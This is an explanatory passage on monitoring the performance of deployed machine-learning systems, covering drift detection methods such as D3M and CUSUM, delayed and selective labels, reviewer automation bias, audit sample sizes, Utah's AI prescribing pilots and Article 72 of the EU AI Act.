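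One refinement, from Li and Kamnitsas (2026) in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, is to calibrate each class separately, because a system's overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. This could help an insurer whose system is overconfident mainly when it refuses claims. But the classes are the system's answers, not kinds of claim, so refused battery claims would still get the same correction as refused storm claims.

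### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare different models that fit the same old data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases, where the old data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Growing disagreement can therefore be a warning of a shift.

Nguyen and colleagues turned this idea into D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a three-step method they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

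1. **Train.** The developers give the system a final layer that outputs a probability distribution over scores where an ordinary system outputs one fixed score per class. Sampling from this distribution produces alternative answers cheaply. The average of the distribution determines the system's actual decisions.
2. **Calibrate.** The developers draw a batch of old cases that they held back from training, say 50, and ignore the labels. They sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers, measure how often each set disagrees with the system's own answers, and record the highest rate. They do this 1,000 times.
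3. **Deploy.** The monitor takes 50 new cases and computes the highest disagreement rate in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

Even when nothing has changed, about 10% of batches trigger an alarm, though the operator can choose a stricter level. Monitoring doesn't require the original training data, which helps hospitals and others who can't keep sensitive records on every device.

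#### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches through all models fitting the old data well, not just a sample. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions and assume no concept shift. If no model that fits the old data well disagrees with the system more on the new cases than on the old ones, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow.

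If the highest disagreement rises, the method detects the rise with high probability, given enough new cases. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the system's error rate on old cases. If ξ is 30%, a system with a 10% error rate on old cases needs about four times as many new cases as one with a 5% rate, other things being equal. If the system is so poor that well-fitting models already disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, the detection rate is of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

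These guarantees concern disagreement, which is weak evidence of error. The paper's condition for proving more error from more disagreement can't be met when inputs shift. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, but a bound in the same proof limits the rise to the size of the shift. An alarm from D3M shows that the old data no longer determine the answers, but the system may still be right. The system can also be wrong without an alarm, for example if the sampled alternatives all treat a battery fire as an ordinary house fire and agree on the wrong decision.

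#### How well it worked

The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which accuracy was known to fall. The heart disease model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains lymph node images from different hospitals. The table shows how often D3M detected each shift.

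| Cases per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, a classifier trained to tell old data from new did better on heart disease (98%) but reached only 4% on CIFAR-10.1 and 59% on Camelyon17. Detectron, an older disagreement method, performed about as well as D3M, but it requires keeping the training data and retraining models during monitoring.

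D3M's resistance to harmless shifts is arguably more useful. Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed in the years after training, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance clearly dropped and all the methods detected the shift.

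The detection rates are probably better than an operator should expect. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly for high detection on the shifted data, which nobody can do before a shift has happened. They also discarded runs with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more on old cases. An operator can run the same false-alarm check before launch, but may need several attempts to find settings that pass. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 cases.

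### Changed customers or broken data

All the estimates so far treat a shift as a real change in the cases, but it may come from a fault in the data, like the feed that stops delivering repair costs. Leest and colleagues (October 2026) show that mistaking one for the other can be worse than assuming no change at all.

Their main example is a music streaming service whose model predicts *churn*, or which customers won't renew. If customers listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if a database join fails and the pipeline fills in zeros, but customers are then no more likely to leave because their listening hasn't changed. The researchers simulated both events and compared two estimators. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in customers. *Optimal transport*, as used here, matches new records to old ones and carries over the old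 outcomes, as if only the recording had changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing customers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
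| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works only for the cause it presupposes, and neither works when both causes operate.

Leest and colleagues propose handling the causes separately. Data pipelines often log whether a join succeeded or how old a stored value is. Engineers can learn from these logs that, say, 40% of new records lack a customer's age, and delete the age from 40% of the old labelled records to match. They then weight the old records to resemble the new customers, using only inputs that the fault did not affect. They estimate current performance by running the model on the altered records and scoring its predictions against the known labels. To estimate how much repairing one fault would improve performance, they repeat the process with that fault undone.

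On the churn data with missing values, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across twelve other datasets, the figures were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score than the combined method did.

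The researchers also followed a churn model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults. Labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a join failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little, so an engineer who repaired the largest fault first would have made the wrong choice. In week 9, the method correctly identified a mix-up in monetary units as the most valuable repair, which it would have missed without weighting for the change in customers.

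The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. It was in the original data, not among the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. The experiments also mostly assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, although the estimates remained useful when engineers knew of only some. The method has not yet been tested on real faults in a working system.

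### Why unlabelled cases can't reveal pure concept shift

Suppose that the home insurer stops covering frost damage on 1 February, nobody updates the system, and February's claims are identical to January's.

| Month | Inputs | System's decision | Correct decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 pipes burst by frost | Pay | Pay | 100% |
| February | The same 100 inputs | Pay | Refuse | 0% |

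The inputs, decisions, confidence scores and disagreement between models are the same in both rows. Any monitor that uses only these will raise an alarm equally often in both months, however much data it has and however sophisticated its calculation, so its detection rate in February equals its false-alarm rate in January.

Garg and colleagues prove a more general version. Without restrictions on the system, an analyst can work out its accuracy on new cases from unlabelled data only if the old data and the analyst's assumptions about the shift determine how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. In the earlier example of the missing repair invoices, an estimator built for covariate shift would give 66% as the share of valid claims and one built for label shift would give 49%, and both would fit the inputs perfectly.

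Each method gets round the problem with an assumption, and each assumption can fail.

| Method | What it assumes | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| PSI and two-sample tests | Harm comes with a visible change in inputs | The insurer excludes frost damage |
| Average confidence | Confidence is still calibrated on the new cases | The system is overconfident on batteries |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of cases below the old cutoff still matches the error rate | Wrong battery decisions stay above the cutoff |
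| Importance weighting and PAPE | The correct answer for a given input is the same as before, and the old data include similar cases | The insurer has never had a battery claim |
| D3M | The correct answers are the same as before, and more errors bring more disagreement | Every alternative mistakes a battery fire for a house fire |
| The method of Leest and colleagues | Logs reveal the data faults, and the unaffected inputs capture how customers have changed | Customers leave for a reason that no input records |

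Unlike the frost example, real concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs. A recession that makes borrowers with the same income more likely to default will probably also lower incomes, which a test might detect. Some concept shifts are also known in advance. The insurer knows when it changes its own policy, so a rule requiring a review of the system whenever the wording changes would work better than any statistical test. A new type of fraud that imitates ordinary claims comes without notice, so someone has to obtain labels to detect it.

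### How far this carries over to language models

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers with a fixed set of answers and often a fixed list of inputs. A language model receives and writes free text, and the company that trained it may not disclose the training data, so an operator often can't compare new requests with what the model learned from. The operator can instead compare them with requests from a period when staff checked the model's answers and found them acceptable. A test can then detect that requests have changed since that period, but not whether the model ever had the knowledge to answer them.

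To apply the PSI, the operator has to sort requests into topics, and a new kind of request may end up under an old topic. Software can also turn each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that reflects its content, and a two-sample test can compare embeddings from different time windows. The test may react to a change of language or writing style that doesn't affect the answers. PAPE and importance weighting are harder to use on embeddings, because estimating the weights requires more labelled cases as the number of inputs grows.

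D3M needs a specially trained final layer and a fixed set of answers, so customers of a hosted model can't use it without changing it. They could ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement, but they would then have to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Confidence carries over somewhat better. As it writes, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words or word fragments, and many providers let customers see the highest of these. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) measures how widely the probabilities are spread at each step and summarises this over the answer. It trains a small classifier on graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct from this summary, then averages the predictions over a topic.

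They tested this on nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using ten sets of science and mathematics questions. With graded answers from only one set, the typical error in estimated accuracy on the other sets was 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, too large to be of much use. With four graded sets, it was 6 to 16 points. The choice of sets also mattered. Using one easy and one very hard set gave errors of 3 to 15 points, while using two of medium difficulty gave 9 to 19. Simple thresholded confidence did about as well or better overall when the score was well chosen.

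As with the aerial photographs, estimates of averages were more accurate than predictions for single cases. Some estimates for a whole set were accurate even though predictions for individual answers were barely better than guessing.

Ordinary conversations rarely have one correct answer, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used scores from another language model as the standard. Their estimates tracked those scores closely for only four of the nine models, and success on the science questions didn't reliably predict which four. A judging model can also share the blind spots of the model it grades. The experiments don't cover agents that work for hours and take many actions, where a confident sentence near the end may rest on an early mistake.

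Even a poor estimate of accuracy can help an operator decide where to look first. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the errors of four text classifiers across 15 domains. Rankings of the domains based on these predictions matched true accuracy better than rankings based on how far the inputs had drifted. They were most reliable when the domains differed widely in accuracy and when the predicted errors resembled the classifiers' real ones. An operator with enough staff to check 200 answers this week could use such a ranking to choose most of them, and pick the rest at random in case the ranking is wrong.

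## Collecting outcomes that arrive late

An operator whose staff check 200 answers in a week has 200 labels by the end of that week, but other outcomes take months to arrive. A borrower defaults in the ninth month of a loan, or a battery owner wins an appeal four months after the refusal. To learn from these later outcomes, the operator has to match each one to the decision behind it and allow for outcomes that never arrive or that the system itself has altered.

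### Matching outcomes to decisions

The home insurer can give every decision a number and print it on every later document about the claim. When a battery owner appeals a refusal, the appeal form includes that decision's number, so software can link the two records without relying on names and dates.

The insurer has to save some facts at once because they change. If it stores only a customer number and looks up the details four months later, it may find a new address and a corrected policy that the system never received. A useful record contains:

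- the date, and the inputs exactly as the system received them
- the versions of the model, its instructions and any cutoffs
- the system's output and confidence, and the type of case
- what people did next, and whether they had seen the system's output first
- the probability that the operator would pick this case for a check
- each outcome, with the date it happened, the date the operator heard of it, and who supplied it

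Joining records is harder when a system runs across several companies' software. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-4), which reports the findings of NIST's 2025 workshops, lists fragmented logging as a barrier. It cites work on groups of agents in which communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. If each component passes the decision number to the next, an engineer can at least reassemble the sequence afterwards.

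Privacy law is another obstacle, because logs may contain personal data that the operator can't share without consent. The operator can replace names with random codes and keep the key to itself, so that an outside auditor can still follow a case from decision to outcome.

### Comparing cases of the same age

Suppose that 10% of a lender's old loans defaulted within a year, in equal numbers each month. The lender then hands its lending decisions to an AI system, and 20% of the new loans will default on the same schedule. After three months, 5% of the new loans have defaulted, compared with 2.5% of the old loans at the same age, so the default rate has doubled. A manager who compares the 5% with the old loans' final 10% will wrongly conclude that the system has halved the rate.

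| Months since the loan | Old loans in default | New loans in default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 6 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 10% | 20% |

The manager's comparison makes the new loans look better than the old ones until month six. At that point, defaults on the new loans reach the old loans' final figure, and half of the new loans' defaults are still to come.

If 5% of the new loans have defaulted by month three, and a quarter of the old defaults had happened by then, the lender can divide 5% by 0.25 and forecast that 20% will default. This forecast is right only if the timing of defaults hasn't changed. If the new defaults are instead spread evenly over the first six months, the total will be 10%, the same as for the old loans, and borrowers are just defaulting earlier. The lender can't distinguish the two cases until month seven, when defaults either stop or continue.

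Dividing by 0.25 also quadruples any random error. With 400 new loans, a 5% default rate is 20 defaults, but chance could easily have made it 12 or 28, so the forecast could be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

Pooling loans of all ages causes a similar mistake when business is growing. If a lender has issued the same number of loans every month for a year and 10% will eventually default, about 5.4% are in default now. If it had tripled its lending in the last three months, the figure would be 4.2%, because more of the loans would be too new to have defaulted. It is also too early to count a refusal as correct while the customer can still appeal.

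### Labels for only some decisions

A lender finds out which of its approvals were mistakes, but not which of its refusals were, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. If the system becomes stricter, the default rate falls, which looks like an improvement to the lender however many reliable borrowers the system is turning away.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. In their bail example, a court must release a defendant to learn whether that person would return for trial. Their method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm picks more of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare the share of the remaining people who failed to return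 with the share among those the stricter judge released. The method requires no work beyond the analysis, but the lenient and strict judges must have received similar cases. It also can't evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judges detained.

A more direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people a month and lends to 20 of them anyway. After a year it has made 240 such loans. If 30% default at a cost of $4,000 each and the rest earn $500 each, the lender loses $204,000 and learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 6 percentage points. It can reduce the loss by making the loans smaller or by choosing more applicants who just missed the cutoff. If it favors those applicants, it has to weight each loan by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it should record that chance. Borrowers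 who default are also harmed, and in medicine a random approval could be dangerous.

The insurer's problem is easier because an adjuster can inspect the battery to learn whether a refused claim was valid, without the insurer paying it. A random audit of refusals therefore takes only the adjuster's time. Random selection is important because volunteers are unrepresentative. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy people respond.

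### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's system warns that 100 patients are likely to return within a month of going home. Without help, 40 of them would. Nurses visit all 100 and prevent half of those returns. Because 20 patients come back, 80 of the warnings look false, although only 60 were.

This makes it hard to interpret an example in *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI). A model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed its standard statistical test, but an oversight committee found that most of its high-risk warnings were wrong. IHI concludes that clinicians will soon ignore such warnings. That's a fair worry if nobody had acted on the warnings behind those figures. If the care team had, some of the apparent false alarms may have been patients whose return to hospital was prevented.

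The error gets worse if developers train the next version on these outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have withdrawn that treatment.

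Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If doctors stop treating a patient because a system predicts death, and the patient then dies, the prediction will count as correct.

The standard remedy is to withhold warnings about a random group of patients and see what happens to them. If the hospital warns nurses about 900 of 1,000 high-risk patients and holds back the other 100, about 40% of the held-back group will return, compared with 20% of the rest. The hospital then knows how accurate the warnings are and how much the visits help. The drawback is about 20 returns that a visit would have prevented.

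Few hospitals would accept this if the predicted event were death. They can instead run the system silently before launch, with nobody acting on its output, or introduce it one ward at a time and compare wards. A silent trial delays the benefit for everyone, and its results go out of date as patients change. Comparing wards assumes they would have had similar results without the system.

### Reviewers who have seen the answer

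Many labels come from an expert who looks at the system's output and agrees or disagrees. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much seeing the output can distort the expert's judgement. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

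If reviewers miss half of a system's errors because the wrong answers look plausible, the error rate measured in an audit will be 5% when the true rate is 10%.

This could matter in Utah's first pilot of AI prescribing, where a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. If the second physician looked only at the disagreements, the figure could only go up. A fair second review would also include a random sample of the agreements, since the first physician may have approved some bad decisions. The clinicians also examined cases that the system had referred to doctors and considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription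 refill pilot program in Utah*, the results came from Doctronic's own physicians, which is another reason to want an outside check.

The remedy is blind review, in which the expert decides the case before seeing the system's answer. This takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the case from the beginning. Experts also disagree with each other, so a third person has to settle some of the differences between the reviewer's answer and the system's before the operator can call them errors.

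A cheaper option is to measure what share of errors reviewers miss. Suppose an insurer slips 20 deliberately wrong decisions into the review queue and adjusters catch 12, or 60%. If they find errors in 3% of real decisions, the true rate is probably nearer 5%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The insurer must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

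### How many cases to check

If a system gets a proportion p of its cases wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 3% error rate and 100 cases, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an audit finds no errors in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
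|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Finding one error in 100 cases raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers miss half of them, the bound after finding no errors in 100 cases is about 6%.

The bound applies to the average case, so an audit can pass a system that fails badly on a small group. Battery claims are 3% of the insurer's total, and the system gets half of them wrong. A random audit of 100 claims has a 22% chance of including none of those errors. If the audit includes three battery claims and all three are correct, the error rate on batteries could be as high as 63%. If the insurer checks 20 battery claims instead, the chance of finding no errors is about one in a million. Some of the auditing effort should go to new or suspicious types of case, and the rest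 should stay random.

For large populations, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the percentage checked. At 15 minutes each, 500 checks take 125 hours and give about the same precision whether the system handles 10,000 cases or a million.

### Utah's acne pilot

A newer pilot in Utah loosens its checks as cases accumulate. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that in October 2026 the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their medical history. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the system may prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and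 refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
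3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

The two numerical targets are weaker evidence than they sound. If agreement is exactly 95% on 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%. It could be higher still if the physicians see the system's prescription before forming their own view.

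If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is 3%. If none of 500 does, it is 0.6%, or one patient in 167. With a true rate of one in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such event in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. The target can therefore catch a gross failure but can't show that serious harm is rare. Doctronic's renewal pilot has larger stages, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 reviewed afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. No serious events in all 1,250 would lower the bound to 0.24%. Smaller numbers are easier to defend for acne creams than for heart or diabetes drugs, and Nolla Health itself argues that acne treatment is low risk.

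Topical acne treatments often need two or three months to take full effect, so the first stage could end before its patients know whether the treatment has worked. Physician agreement is an early substitute for that outcome. The company should assess stage one patients again three months into treatment and compare them with later patients at the same point.

In the third stage, the strength of the check depends on how many people use the app. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is 100 cases, and finding no errors in them suggests that the overall error rate is below about 3%. At 200 prescriptions a month, the sample is only 20 cases, and finding no errors suggests only that the rate is below about 14%. Setting a minimum number of checks each month would fix this. Reviewing every side effect also helps, but only if patients connect their side effects with the treatment and report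 them.

The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between that Utah office and Nolla Health, allows the company to give individual patients' data, with identifying details removed, to outside auditors vetted by the office for validation. The agreement runs for 12 months from launch. It makes the company responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. It also states that Utah is not endorsing the product.

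### Why outcome data are scarce

Most operators collect far less than this. For NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They report the obstacles people named but don't measure how common each one is.

Several of those obstacles concern *ground truth*, another name for labels. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that calls labels after deployment "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". With language models, there may be no reliable reference for deciding whether an answer is correct. Tracking performance over long periods also takes extra logging and patience. Some participants were unsure whether anyone had set a baseline for comparison.

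Missing labels make *drift*, a gradual shift in the cases or decline in performance, harder to recognise. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. One also asked how drift monitoring differs when operators act quickly on what they find. The hospital has a similar problem with the returns it prevents.

Workshop participants also said that customers must want monitoring before developers have a reason to build it, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. They described a habit of moving fast even in fields where mistakes are serious. Most of these remarks came from people who work on monitoring and may want more of it, but IHI describes a similar shortage of monitoring in health care. Linking predictions to what later happens to patients takes a lot of work. Ready-made tools for tracking performance continuously don't exist yet, and most health organisations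 rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. IHI recommends that they at least set a schedule, name the measures, and decide which results would trigger a formal re-evaluation.

### The monitoring duty in the EU

Where incentives are weak, the law can require monitoring. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them. They must have a written plan and a documented monitoring system in proportion to the risk. For as long as the AI system is in use, they must actively collect and analyse data on its performance and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide, adds that the results should feed back into risk management. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals but not settling home insurance claims, so the duty probably wouldn't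 apply to the insurer's system.

It isn't entirely clear when the duty starts. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but didn't name Article 72 among them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats the duty as already in force for AI in some regulated products.

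That reading fits the wording of the commencement article, but other parts of the law count against it. The rules that define a high-risk system, and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, which would be strange if providers had needed a plan a year earlier. Article 72 is therefore better read as having practical force from December 2027 and August 2028, though a cautious maker of regulated products would prepare its plan now.

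Even then, the amended Act exempts high-risk systems from the duty if they were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without its provider ever coming under Article 72.

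## Setting an alarm on late outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the operator has to decide when they are bad enough to act on. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week and normally gets 4% of them wrong. Staff pick 50 of each week's decisions at random, but the correct answers take eight weeks to arrive. An ordinary week's batch contains two errors on average, but about one in 20 will contain five or more by chance.

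### Why weekly significance tests fail

An alarm at five errors is therefore a 5% significance test and, like the weekly tests for shift, is very likely to raise a false alarm within a year. Raising the cutoff to six reduces false alarms to about one every 70 weeks, but if the error rate doubled to 8%, only one batch in five would reach the cutoff. Each test also leaves out the evidence from earlier weeks.

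Pooling all the data so far keeps that evidence but doesn't solve the problem, because every new look is another chance of a false alarm. With a standard two-sided test on steadily growing data, 50 looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 32%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations and recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as the data arrived. The share of sequences with a false alarm soon passed the intended 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the looks keeps the overall rate within 10%, but it makes detection slower than necessary because it ignores the overlap between the data at successive looks.

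### The cumulative sum rule

The *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed. It comes from industrial quality control, and hospitals use it to monitor surgeons. After each labelled case X, the score W becomes

W_new = max(0, W_old + ln(f₁(X) / f₀(X)))

Here f₀(X) is the probability of that result if nothing has changed, and f₁(X) is its probability if the system has got worse. The alarm goes off when W passes a chosen threshold.

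To detect a rise from 4% to 8%, each error adds ln(0.08/0.04), or 0.693, to the score. Each correct case adds ln(0.92/0.96), which is −0.043. The article *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same formula for surgical outcomes. While the error rate stays at 4%, the average case lowers the score by 0.013, so it keeps returning to zero. At 8% the average case raises it by 0.0163. With a threshold of 4, the alarm takes roughly 4/0.0163, or 246 labelled cases, which is five weeks at 50 a week. (This is a little pessimistic, because it ignores the resets at zero. The true average is nearer 200.)

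The resets stop a good year from offsetting a bad month and hiding it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review by Halme and Koivunen (2026), reports Moustakides's proof that no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay. That holds only if f₀ and f₁ are right. If the error rate rises to 6%, a score designed for 8% gains on average only a tenth as much per case as it would at 8%. *CGR-CUSUM*, a method for monitoring survival after medical procedures, estimates the size of the increase from the data. The estimate takes time to settle, so detection can be slower than if the size had been guessed correctly in advance.

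Halme and Koivunen also show that, with a threshold of b, the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least eᵇ. For a threshold of 4, that minimum is only 55 cases, or about a week, and an alarm that went off falsely that often would be useless. The actual average in this example is about 4,800 cases, or 95 weeks. An operator should therefore simulate the rule at its own system's normal error rate before choosing a threshold.

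### More labels, faster labels or a lower threshold

The first label from after the change arrives eight weeks late, and the alarm needs five weeks of labels, so the error rate has been 8% for 13 weeks by the time the alarm goes off. At 1,000 decisions a week, that is 13 × 1,000 × 4%, or about 520 extra errors.

| Change | Weeks to alarm | Extra errors | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
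| None | 13 | 520 | 95 |
| 100 labels a week | 10.5 | 420 | 48 |
| Labels after four weeks | 9 | 360 | 95 |
| Threshold of 2 | 10.5 | 420 | 9 |
| Every decision labelled, threshold of 7 | 8.4 | 340 | 100 |

Halving the label delay causes no additional false alarms and helps more than doubling the number of labels or halving the threshold, both of which make false alarms more frequent. Labelling every decision helps slightly more than halving the delay, but it takes 20 times as many labels, and the operator still waits eight weeks for the first one.

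Which change saves more time depends on which wait is longer. If labels took two weeks, halving that delay would save one week, while doubling the number of labels would save two and a half. For most operators with slow outcomes, the best option is probably a random audit. If staff can check 50 decisions within a week of each being made, the alarm comes after six weeks and 240 extra errors. The slow outcomes can still reveal mistakes that the auditors missed.

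Operators can also save labels for when they are most needed. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, uses a change in the inputs to trigger intensive labelling but raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels. In data on Americans' incomes, the inputs to a model built for California changed by similar amounts in Washington, DC and in South Dakota, so an alarm based on inputs would have treated the two places alike. But the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

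Cao proves that any rule that ignores the inputs has an extra delay, because a change can happen just after one label and go unnoticed until the next. If staff label one case in 100, this delay can last for 99 unlabelled cases. The trigger avoids the delay when a harmful change also alters the inputs, but a harmless change can make it request nearly every label. Cao's model also assumes that labels arrive as soon as someone requests them, so the method wouldn't shorten the eight weeks.

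### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM will raise a false alarm sooner or later, even if nothing changes. An *anytime-valid* test instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks the data.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 4% to 8%. Each error doubles the gambler's money, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.958. If the error rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich. If M is the gambler's money and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm,

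P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% limit, the operator raises the alarm when the gambler has $20.

The logarithms of 2 and 0.958 are 0.693 and −0.043, so the logarithm of the gambler's money moves in the same steps as the CUSUM example, but without the resets. Leaving out the resets can delay the alarm. If the error rate is already 8% when betting starts, the gambler reaches $20 after about 184 labelled cases. If the system first has a good year, with 2,600 labelled cases at a 4% error rate, the $1 shrinks to less than a trillionth of a cent. When the error rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 2,300 more cases to reach $20, which takes most of another year.

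Restarting the test regularly fixes this, but the guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm, as with CUSUM. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used both kinds of test on models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model can underestimate how many will while still ranking homeowners correctly. Xu therefore monitored the overall level of early repayment separately from how strongly the model's scores were related to it. A wrong level needs only a simple adjustment, but a weaker relationship calls for a review of the model.

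Monitoring of two models began in January 2016. One was retrained every January and the other was left as it was in 2015. The level alarm went off for both in January 2018. A test with a fixed start, designed to detect a relationship weaker than a set limit, never reached its threshold of 20 for either model. A rule with monthly restarts, designed to detect any change in the relationship, found a weakening in the frozen model in April 2018 and a strengthening in the retrained one in August 2019. An alarm can therefore mean that the system has improved. Because the two tests were designed to detect different things, their results don't isolate the effect of restarting.

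### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

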